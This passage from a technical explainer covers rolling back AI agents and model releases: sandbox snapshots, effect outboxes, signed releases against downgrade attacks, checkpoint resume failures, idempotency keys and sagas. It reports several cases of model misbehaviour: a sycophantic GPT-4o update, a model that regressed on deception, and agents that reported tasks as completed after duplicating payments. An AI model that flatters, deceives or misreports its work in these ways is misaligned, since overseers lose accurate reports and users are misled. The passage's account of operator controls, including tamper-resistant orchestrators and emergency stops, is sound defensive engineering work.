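Restored files and memory must also come from the same moment, or the program will act on files that no longer match its memory. DeltaBox saves only between actions, and after a restore it lets the agent continue only when both the files and memory are in place. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that resuming may be unsafe even when the two match.

A memory snapshot also copies any credentials in memory. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely unless someone deletes them, so a password in one could remain stored for months after the session ends. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox also prevents this.

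An operator needs to control when a rollback happens. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides when to rewind and which checkpoint to return to. That helps an agent recover from its own mistakes, but an operator using it as a safety control could only request a rollback. Crab takes its snapshots from outside the agent. It detects the end of each step by monitoring the traffic between the agent and the model, and it holds back the model's next reply until the snapshot is complete.

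### An outbox for effects that cannot be undone

Restoring a snapshot brings back only what the snapshot covers, which is its *recovery boundary*. An *external effect* is a change outside that boundary, such as a sent email or a payment. An *effect outbox* holds external effects until a check outside the sandbox releases them, much like the staging area in *Kairos*.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a working outbox for agents that maintain software projects. While the agent runs, it can read the project but can only queue changes to it. After the agent exits, conventional software checks the queue in three stages:

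1. It removes any kind of change that the project's owner has not allowed, and enforces limits such as three proposals per run.
2. It screens the text for unwanted content, such as web links.
3. It removes credentials and other secrets.

Only output that passes all three checks leaves the sandbox. The agent is no longer running by then, so it cannot try something else if its output is refused. But the checks would not catch a subtle flaw in a permitted code change, so someone still has to review the code.

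### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a bug that prints the wrong due date on invoices. A design that combines these mechanisms would work as follows:

1. The orchestrator, running outside the sandbox, starts a small virtual machine from a prepared snapshot. The company's code sits in a read-only layer, with an empty writable layer above it.
2. The agent runs the tests and finds that it needs another software package. The proxy allows the download because the package site is on its list.
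3. The orchestrator takes a snapshot. The agent then runs a script that corrupts the test database.
4. The orchestrator restores the snapshot, which brings back the code, the database and the running database server. It adds a note to the agent's history about what went wrong.
5. The agent tries a different fix and the tests pass. It asks to open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the main code, and the request goes into the outbox.
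6. The orchestrator ends the session. Software outside the sandbox checks the request and reruns the tests in a fresh sandbox, and a developer reads the changes.
7. If the developer accepts them, a program outside the sandbox opens the pull request with a credential the agent never held. Otherwise the orchestrator deletes the request and the writable layer.

An operator can kill this agent any time before step 7 and lose little except its work. The model provider will still have received the code the agent read, and the package site will have a record of the download.

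The note in step 4 matters because a restored agent can easily make the same mistake again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

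### What snapshots cost

The time a snapshot takes depends on what it saves and what else the machine is doing, so figures from different tests are not directly comparable.

| System | Workload | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Replayed SWE-bench sessions with frequent backtracking | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, run on the same server | Same sessions | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
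| E2B, company's own figures | None stated | About 4 s per GiB of memory | About 1 s |
| Crab, files only | Replayed agent sessions, mostly command-line tasks | Roughly 20–100 ms | Not given separately |
| Crab, with running programs | Same | Roughly 700–1,000 ms | Not given separately |

*The first two rows are averages from Dong and colleagues, and the last two are typical ranges from Wu and colleagues.*

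DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's next output, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Across 12 sessions, saving and restoring added 1% to 2% to the time spent on the model and its actions, compared with 64% to 86% for E2B. These sessions are an extreme case, since they averaged about 28 restores each. An operator who rolls back only after an incident would hardly notice whether a restore took 2 or 425 milliseconds. The time to save matters more, because saves happen throughout the agent's work.

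Part of DeltaBox's speed comes from weaker isolation. E2B restores a whole virtual machine and waits for it to respond, whereas DeltaBox restores programs inside one that is already running. Alternative attempts at the same task therefore share a kernel and a network proxy. That is reasonable for several attempts by one agent, but it would be a poor way to separate different customers' agents.

Crab saves time by taking a snapshot only after steps that leave a lasting change, which a monitor in the host's kernel detects. Up to 87% of steps left none. Wu and colleagues ran as many as 96 sandboxes on one 128-core server and crashed every task once. Tasks still finished within 1.9% of the time they took with no crashes and no snapshots. When the researchers instead saved everything after every step, Claude Code's command-line tasks took up to 3.78 times as long, because the sandboxes were competing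 for storage. Skipping a snapshot is safe only if the monitor never misses a change, and it missed none in 2,063 steps the researchers had labelled by hand.

A snapshot can also be a poor emergency stop. At E2B's stated rate, a sandbox with 8 GiB of memory takes about 32 seconds to pause. E2B can reject a pause request if it is still finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox, and the agent then keeps running. In an emergency, the operator should close the proxy and the outbox before pausing the sandbox.

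### Work that cannot wait

The invoice task suits this design because nobody outside the company has to respond before the agent finishes. To find a new supplier for 400 pumps, however, the agent has to email several suppliers, wait for their answers and reserve the stock before another buyer takes it. If the outbox holds every email until the session ends, no supplier can reply. Releasing the emails immediately lets the agent do the job, but restoring a snapshot will not take them back.

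Dong and colleagues note that undoing a change to a remote service needs cooperation from outside the sandbox, such as a supplier that accepts cancellations. Faster snapshots do not help undo these changes.

The company can still have the agent compare offers and draft messages inside the sandbox, while a gateway releases emails and reservations one at a time, with limits on their number and value. Checking each one takes time, especially if a person does it. If the pumps will sell out within seconds, the company has to let some orders through unchecked and accept that it may not be able to cancel them.

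## How is a deployed model returned to an earlier version?

If the model itself is faulty, the operator has to replace the weights that every session uses. Deleting a sandbox's writable layer discards only one session's work, and the next session starts with the same weights. Replacing the weights can be quick, but only if the company prepared for it before releasing the model.

### From a file of numbers to a live service

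A company that wants to be able to roll back releases each weight version in roughly these steps:

1. Engineers save the weights as a file that nobody may edit afterwards. They compute its *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the whole file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so the hash identifies this weight version.
2. An authorized person or system signs the hash, so that any server can check that it is loading the file the company approved.
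3. The company adds an entry to a *registry*, its catalogue of weight versions. The entry records the hash, the signature, the version that training started from, the training data and the test results.
4. Applications request the model by an *alias*, a fixed name such as "purchasing-model", and routing software links that name to one weight version.
5. The routing software sends a small share of requests to the new version, perhaps 1%, and raises the share in stages while staff and automatic monitors watch for problems.
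6. If the new version misbehaves, an operator points the alias back to the old one. New requests then go to the old weights, and nobody has to change the applications.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that developers could use the alias "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" to get a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant. Customers can usually request a fixed version instead. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026), a guide for website owners, covers aliases and fixed version names at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pinning a fixed version protects a customer from unexpected changes, but a customer who pinned a faulty version stays on it when the provider points the alias to an earlier one. The provider has to disable or redirect the fixed name as well.

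A signed hash shows which file the company approved, but it doesn't show which file produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on running models, lists deployers who lie about which model they are running as one of the threats to those controls. A company can set its own servers to reject any file with the wrong hash, but an outside customer mostly has to trust what the provider says about which model is running.

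Releasing a version gradually limits the harm from a fault but also delays its discovery. Suppose a fault appears in one session in 10,000, and the service handles a million sessions a day. If 1% of sessions go to the new version, it handles 10,000 a day. The chance that the fault appears at least once on the first day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 sessions, or three days, and someone still has to recognise the fault when it appears.

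### GPT-4o in April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, its measurements had not detected that the new version was sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
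| Friday, April 25 | OpenAI completes the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, the fault is clear; late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce it |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback finishes, about 24 hours after it began |

OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update reached free users first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI took a full day to complete it, to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Changing the system prompt was faster and partly fixed the problem, which gave the company time to carry out the rollback.

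A slower release might not have helped much. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because the ratings were favourable. A longer trial would probably have produced similar ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the fault, although each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rollback suits this kind of failure because the operator can restore an earlier version without first working out which changes caused it.

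Rollback can start sooner when a monitor already measures the relevant behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automatic monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

### What has to go back with the weights

The same weights can behave very differently with other instructions or settings. A company therefore needs to record a *release*, meaning the weight version and the instructions, settings and all other software that ran with it.

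| Part of the release | What it does | What can go wrong if only the weights go back |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | Wording that corrected the new weights may mislead the old ones |
| Tool definitions | Describe each tool and the inputs it takes | The old model may fill in a field wrongly |
| Safety classifiers | Screen the model's inputs and outputs | Settings tuned to the new model may miss the old one's failures |
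| Sampling settings | Control randomness, length and reasoning time | The old model runs in a way nobody tested |
| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights trained for one base model | The adapter may not fit, or may change the old model unpredictably |
| Caches | Save calculations or answers for reuse | The service may reuse results from the withdrawn version |

In the clearest rollbacks of 2026, companies restored these surrounding parts and left the weights alone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding agent to three changes:

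- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the agent faster. It reversed the change on April 7, after users complained.
- On March 26, it shipped software meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's text. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

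The length limit affected both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so moving users back to the older model would not have fixed the fault. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems. A dated record of each release would have shown investigators which settings each affected user had, though it would not have identified the cause by itself.

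OpenAI reversed a change to a single setting in GPT-5.2 Thinking. On January 10, 2026, it shortened two of the model's reasoning-time options and unintentionally shortened a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4.

A rollback of weights is harder to find in 2026. OpenAI's notes list none from January to mid-August, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists none in its later entries, which run to November 24. Companies may not announce every rollback, so this is only weak evidence that none took place. To make GPT-6 flatter users less, OpenAI released a new update in October instead of restoring an old version. A month earlier it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse on deception and on asking for authorization, according to Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026). OpenAI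 caught this before release, so it had nothing to roll back. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was not a rollback either, since Anthropic put the model back online 19 days later (Info-Tech Research Group, *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, 2026).

### How a rollback made things worse at Knight Capital

Restoring only part of a release can do more damage than the original fault. This happened at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

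Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a trading programme due to start on August 1. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The staged installation could not expose the mistake because the programme's orders only began arriving on August 1.

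That morning, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders to the market. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

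The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss came from the rollback, but it said in its order that removing the code "worsened the problem".

Knight's staff had restored the old code without restoring the old meaning of the flag. An agent's tools can create the same mismatch. Suppose a new release of the purchasing agent changes the ordering tool so that a quantity means single pumps instead of boxes of ten. To buy 400 pumps, the old release outputs "40" and the new one outputs "400". If the operator restores the old weights and prompt but leaves the new tool in place, the agent orders 40 pumps. If the operator restores only the old tool, it orders 4,000.

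A rollback must therefore restore every server to a combination the company has tested, and a second person or a program should check the result. The SEC also found that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. For an agent, the equivalent is to block its tool calls before changing versions, so that a mistake in the rollback produces failed requests instead of market orders.

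### What it costs to keep the old version ready

Moving an alias takes effect at once only if some servers already have the old weights loaded. A hypothetical model with 400 billion one-byte weights would take up 400 of the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A second version would not fit in the remaining 240 gigabytes, which hold calculations for the sessions in progress.

A company with 100 of these servers would have several options.

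| Where the old version is | What it costs | Time to load it on one server |
|---|---|---|
| Already loaded on 100 extra servers | Twice as many servers | None |
| Already loaded on 10 extra servers | 10% more servers | None, but for only a tenth of the traffic |
| In each server's ordinary memory | 400 GB of cheaper memory per server | About 2 seconds |
| On each server's own disk | 400 GB of disk space per server | About 80 seconds |
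| In a shared archive | One stored copy | About 7 minutes, or more if many servers read at once |

*Hypothetical figures, assuming 25 GB a second into each chip from ordinary memory, 5 GB a second per server from disk and 1 GB a second per server from the archive.*

Besides loading the earlier version, each server has to finish or hand over its current sessions, and someone has to check that the restored version works, which adds to the delay. If the company converts ten servers at a time and each group takes ten minutes, converting all 100 takes 100 minutes. During that time, the ten extra servers can serve the agents whose mistakes would cost the most, such as those that make payments. The other agents can wait with their tool calls blocked.

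A company also has to keep the old weights and software that can run them in case it needs to go back. After users objected to the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI promised to bring back GPT-4o, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts. It could restore the model only because it still had a working copy.

Newer models tend to stay in ChatGPT only briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in July 2026, and OpenAI plans to remove it from ChatGPT on December 23. A model removed from one product may still be available elsewhere. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October, outside developers kept their access, so some servers continued to run it. Restoring a version that is still running is much easier than restoring one from an archive.

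### Which version is safe to restore?

When engineers roll back a faulty model, the latest version that showed no symptoms may already contain the fault. In a hypothetical family of models, engineers trained each version from the one before. They added some bad data when training version 2, but its effects became visible only in version 4.

| Version | Carries the effects of the bad data | Visible symptoms | Has a later safety fix |
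|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Version 3 has the same hidden fault, though it looks like the natural replacement. Only version 1 predates the bad data, and it lacks the safety fix. The operator can see this from the registry's record of ancestry and training data. Without that record, the operator could judge only by the symptoms. The record needs to cover training data as well as ancestry, because two separately trained models can learn the same fault from the same data.

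Model versions can also share a fault when the same software runs them. In August 2025 an update to Anthropic's inference software reduced the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours. According to the company's notice, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic rolled back the software for Opus 4.1 and then found the same problem in the older Opus 4. Switching to the older model would not have solved the problem.

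An earlier version may also lack protections that users have come to depend on. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and began sending it such conversations, which had previously gone to slower reasoning models. If OpenAI had later restored the old weights but kept the new routing, people in distress would have reached a model without the new training. To roll back safely, OpenAI would have had to restore the old routing too.

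To choose a version, an operator can start by estimating when the cause of the failure entered the system and ruling out every version that inherited it. The operator should then test the remaining versions on the inputs that triggered the failure and run current safety tests on them, since the tests from their original release may be out of date. Controls outside the model can make up for some missing fixes. For example, Version 1 might be acceptable with newer classifiers and fewer tools. If no version passes, the operator should keep the service stopped or tightly confined until a repaired version is ready.

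Often nobody knows the cause of a fault in the first hours. Restoring the previous complete release is a reasonable temporary choice in that case if the fault is mild, such as flattery. It's a poor choice when the evidence suggests that someone planted the fault, because a planted fault may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it, and ordinary tests may never include that input.

### Allowing a rollback but blocking a downgrade

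Old versions are also useful to attackers. An attacker who cannot forge a company's signature may still have a copy of an old release with a known weakness. The signature on that release is genuine, so a server that checks only signatures will accept it. Many software-update systems prevent this *downgrade attack* by numbering each release. A device stores the highest number it has installed and rejects any release with a lower one.

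Applied directly to weight versions, that rule would also block a legitimate rollback. The solution is to number the releases separately from the weights, so that going back to old weights counts as a new release:

| Release number | Weight version | Safety classifiers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | A | Old | Replaced |
| 42 | B | New | Faulty |
| 43 | A | New | Deliberate rollback |

Suppose the servers are running release 42, and the company reissues weight version A from release 41 as release 43. The servers accept release 43 because its number is higher and an authorized person has signed it. They reject a replayed copy of release 41, although it contains the same weights. Release 43 keeps the newer classifiers, so the company has to test them with weight version A before signing. The company can separately publish a signed list of weight versions that are too dangerous to restore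 under any release number.

The servers must store the highest number somewhere that neither the agent nor an ordinary administrator can reset. Releases should also expire unless the company renews them, because otherwise an attacker who blocks all updates could keep a server on a faulty release indefinitely.

Signing takes time, especially if the company requires two people to approve each release. To avoid that delay in an emergency, the company could sign the rollback as release 43 when it publishes release 42, and store it. Anyone who stole release 43 could force a rollback, but only to a combination the company had already approved. Publishing release 44 would make the stolen copy useless.

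### What the old weights inherit

Restoring earlier weights does not undo what the model has already done. When OpenAI finished its rollback on April 29, people still had whatever advice the sycophantic version had given them. Rolling back an agent likewise does not recall the emails it has sent or cancel the orders it has placed. A request already in progress may also finish on the faulty weights unless the operator cancels it.

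The restored model may also continue from text that the faulty one wrote. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models. If a rollback worked the same way, the restored model would receive a history containing the withdrawn version's output. If the faulty version had written a plan to order the pumps twice, the restored one might well carry it out. The operator can avoid this by starting new sessions or by also restoring the agent's execution state from a checkpoint.

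## What can restoring a checkpoint undo, and what can it not?

A restore can undo only changes inside the checkpoint's recovery boundary. It can remove the purchasing agent's order for 400 pumps from the agent's history, but not from the supplier's system, which is outside that boundary. The agent then continues as if it had never placed the order.

### Three places to draw the boundary

*Safe to Resume?* examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and found three common choices of what to save. Some save *framework state*, the records an agent framework keeps of its work, such as the conversation, intermediate results and the steps still to run. Others save the files in the agent's workspace. A third group saves a whole machine, including its memory and running programs.

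| System | What a checkpoint covers | When the system saves one | What a restore does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | After each step of the workflow | Runs every later step again |
| CrewAI | Framework state | After each completed task, by default | Skips tasks already recorded as complete |
| Hermes | Workspace files | Before the agent changes files | Restores files and removes the last turn of the conversation |
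| Cline | Workspace files, matched to a point in the conversation | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the conversation or both |
| E2B | Files, memory and running programs in a sandbox | When the developer's code requests it | Starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

How much a restore can undo depends on the system's settings as well as its design. LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the documentation for LangGraph, describes three modes of saving. The first saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash partway through leaves no intermediate state to restore. The second saves while the next step is running, with a small risk that a crash loses the checkpoint. The third, which is the slowest, finishes saving before the next step starts.

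Hermes, a general-purpose agent, has more gaps. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, checkpoints are off by default, and they leave out files over 10 megabytes and projects with more than 50,000 files. Hermes takes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container, so the operator then has to rely on the container's own snapshots. If a checkpoint fails, the agent changes the files anyway. That is acceptable for a convenience feature, but a safety control should block the change until it has saved a copy.

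A checkpoint can also cover more than a single machine. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that cover an app's files, the conversation with the agent and the connected databases. Replit can include the databases because, unlike a supplier's order system, they are part of the environment it manages.

### What the agent resumes with

Suppose the orchestrator saves a checkpoint at time *t*₀ and restores it at a later time *t*₁. Let *K* be the parts of the agent system that the checkpoint covers, *R* the parts it leaves out, and *W* the outside world. In the model that *Safe to Resume?* develops, the agent resumes from

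(*K* at *t*₀, *R* at some other time, *W* at *t*₁).

The parts in *R* may have kept running until *t*₁ or restarted from scratch. Even if every part in *K* is a perfect copy, the combination may never have existed before. The study identifies five ways this goes wrong.

*Missing state* means the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent might check a settings file and note in its history that the file is valid. After a crash, the framework restores the note, but the workspace is recreated from its original template. The agent then deploys a settings file that nobody has checked.

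With *inconsistent state*, the checkpoint covers everything relevant, but its parts come from different moments. The agent that fixed the invoice bug might get back its code from before the fix and its conversation from after the tests passed. It might then submit the faulty code as tested. Cline makes this possible by letting users restore files and conversation separately. In Hermes, a restore can take the files back many turns while taking the conversation back only one.

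The outside world may have changed since the checkpoint. For example, if an employee leaves after an agent saves a list of current staff, the restored agent could send that person the next internal report. Vague wording makes such mistakes more likely. The study found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state that depended on outside context, most often "now", which refers to a different time after a restore. Recording the actual date or file version avoids this ambiguity.

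*Replay can turn out differently* because models and many tools can give different outputs for the same input. For example, an agent might test new software with a random sample of its test suite and find a defect, but crash before saving the result. After the restore, it might draw a different sample, miss the defect and release the software.

Finally, a restore can leave *forgotten external effects*. Suppose an agent requests a new access key from a cloud service and crashes before recording which key it received. After the restore, it requests a second key and manages that one, while the first stays active but untracked.

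### How often this happens

To measure these failures, the study ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs. It chose one checkpoint at random from each run, restored it with the framework's own mechanism and re-ran the relevant later steps. It counted only differences that could change the outcome of the task.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All executions |
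|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Different outcome on replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
| Forgotten external effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

*Percentages for each framework are calculated from the counts in* Safe to Resume?

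E2B's whole-machine snapshots showed neither missing nor inconsistent state, because they save files and memory together. LangGraph and CrewAI leave out the workspace, so state was missing in most runs, but everything they do save comes from a single moment. Hermes and Cline also save the files but don't tie them firmly to the conversation, which reduced missing state somewhat but introduced inconsistent state in about 70% of runs. Saving more of the state therefore helps much less if the saved parts can get out of sync.

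E2B's clean result also depends on the orchestrator running inside the sandbox. When the agent might tamper with it, the orchestrator should run outside, but then a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include the orchestrator's history. The operator has to save that history at the same moment as the snapshot and restore the two together.

The 2.3% figure for forgotten effects is weak evidence about agents that pay suppliers or send email. Most of the benchmark tasks involve local files, local databases or simulated settings, and few could have shown the failure because few leave a lasting change in an outside service. For the 67.7% replay figure, the study re-ran each candidate three times and counted any difference that could alter the outcome. Such differences are common when sampling from a model and often harmless, but they mean that an operator can't expect a restored agent to repeat what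 it did before.

### A payment made just before a crash

Suppose the invoice for the pumps is $12,000. A manager approves it, and the orchestrator saves a checkpoint in which the payment is approved but not yet made. The orchestrator then sends the request, the payment service transfers the money, and the orchestrator crashes before saving the confirmation. On restart it restores the checkpoint, finds an approved payment with no confirmation, and pays again.

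Recording the payment before making it only changes the error.

| Order of steps | State after a crash between them | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record | Money sent, no record | The agent pays twice |
| Record, then pay | Record saved, no money sent | The supplier never gets paid |

*Safe to Resume?* tested recording an action before and after performing it, using 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource. It forced a failure between the action and the recording, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Recording afterwards failed in 90 workflows, and recording beforehand failed in 93. These results show that neither order is safe, but they don't measure how often a real crash would cause trouble, because the test put every failure at the worst possible moment.

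An agent can check whether the payment went through before trying again, but this doesn't reliably prevent duplicates. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of trials.

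Li proves that checking alone cannot close this gap. Suppose a request times out. Either it is lost, or it will take effect after a delay δ. Until the delayed request takes effect and becomes visible, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task when the request is lost must resend it by some time *T*. If δ is longer than *T* plus the lag in the service's records, the agent will also resend a request that was only delayed, and both copies will take effect. Waiting helps only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. With simulated delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of trials.

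The better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to a request. The service stores the label with the result and, if a second request arrives with the same label, returns that result without paying again. Resending is therefore safe whatever happened to the original. When Li made every simulated service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% of trials to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key for a delayed request caused a duplicate.

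The orchestrator should therefore create the key, not the model. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes each request afresh, so a retry can differ from the original, and a key computed from the request's content may no longer match. The orchestrator also has to store the key where a restore cannot erase it. A *durable effect record*, a log outside the recovery boundary, does this in three steps:

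1. Before paying, the orchestrator writes the invoice number, the amount and a new key to the log.
2. It sends the payment request with that key.
3. It adds the payment service's confirmation to the log entry.

If an entry has no confirmation after a crash, the payment may or may not have gone through. The orchestrator can resend the request with the same key if the company still wants to pay. Otherwise, it should only check the payment's status with the service, because resending would make the payment if the first request had been lost.

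AWS, Amazon's cloud company, lists checkpoints without idempotency among common mistakes, and LangChain tells developers to make their workflows idempotent. But this works only if the external service supports it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents a design for running agents, reviews earlier systems and finds that their guarantees for external effects all depend on explicit mechanisms of limited scope, such as saving a completion record in the same indivisible step as the change itself.

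A *transaction* extends that idea by making several changes take effect together or not at all. If the payment ledger and the agent's progress record are in one database, a single transaction can cover both, so a crash cannot leave one updated without the other. Separate companies' systems can share a transaction only if they all support a common protocol. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that long transactions also cause severe slowdowns or chains of rollbacks. A supplier, for example, is unlikely to lock its stock records while an agent compares freight prices.

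Operators shouldn't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, whichever method they use. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials where they had duplicated an action.

### Which actions can anyone undo?

Keys and transactions prevent a second payment, but they neither prevent nor reverse a single payment that the agent should never have made. Whether anyone can undo a mistaken action depends on what the action was.

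*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. The first, and the only one a backup satisfies, is that someone recorded the earlier state in full. The second is that whoever is recovering can write that state back without another person's help. The third is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

| Class | Remedy | Example from the pump order |
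|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Put back the exact earlier state | A draft order in the company's own system |
| Compensable | Take a new action that offsets the first at a known, limited cost | A paid order that the supplier will refund for a 5% fee |
| Irreversible | None | The company's highest acceptable price, sent to the supplier by mistake |

Waghmare and Sufi also have a class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and another for actions that take a person or open-ended effort to recover from. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115, or 57%, as irreversible. These labels are draft judgements made with an AI's help. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders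 might have noticed a change and who could carry out the recovery, neither of which is clear from a tool's name.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses similar classes and argues that only different tools or workflows, not a better model, can make an action easier to undo. For example, a developer could add a cancellation function or move the irreversible step to the end. This is true of actions already taken, but a better model might take fewer wrong actions.

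Reversing even a reversible action can destroy work that other people have since done on the same material. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original, which erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's change kept the other person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so the recovery would have passed a test that compared only the beginning and end states.

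Nous Research's Hermes now records a fingerprint of each file it writes. When it restores a checkpoint, it skips any file that no longer matches its fingerprint, because a person has probably edited it. The user can override this and restore everything. Hermes also saves the current state before each restore, so a user can reverse a mistaken rollback.

### Sagas

In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced the *saga*, a method for work that spans several outside services and doesn't share a single transaction. It splits a long job into short transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and pairs each with a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If the job fails after step *k*, the system runs *C*ₖ, then *C*ₖ₋₁, and so on back to *C*₁.

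For the pump order, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve 400 pumps | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Pay a deposit | Request a refund |
| 3 | Book a lorry | Cancel the booking |

If no lorry is available, step 3 fails. The orchestrator then requests the refund before releasing the pumps, working in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, the supplier might not refund a deposit for a reservation it can no longer find. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing workflows that an AI has written, enforces this order by rejecting any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one. It adds each compensation to the history as a new entry and keeps the original, so investigators can still see what happened.

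A saga leaves more lasting effects than a restore within the boundary. Between steps 1 and 3, other buyers saw 400 fewer pumps in stock, and one of them may have gone elsewhere. The refund can arrive late, incur a fee or fail. Each compensating action also crosses a network, so it needs its own idempotency key. Without one, a crash during recovery could trigger two refunds. Tallam warns that if several agents' actions overlap, compensating for one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

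Some steps have no compensating action, and these should come as late in the saga as possible. Tallam's architecture requires explicit permission for them in advance. For other steps, permission to take an action also covers compensating for it if the conditions for the action stop being true. *Agent libOS* instead treats every compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorization. Advance permission is faster and suits routine failures. After a security incident, separate authorization is safer, because a refund is also a transfer of money and the agent requesting it may be the one the operator has just stopped.

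### Who runs the recovery?

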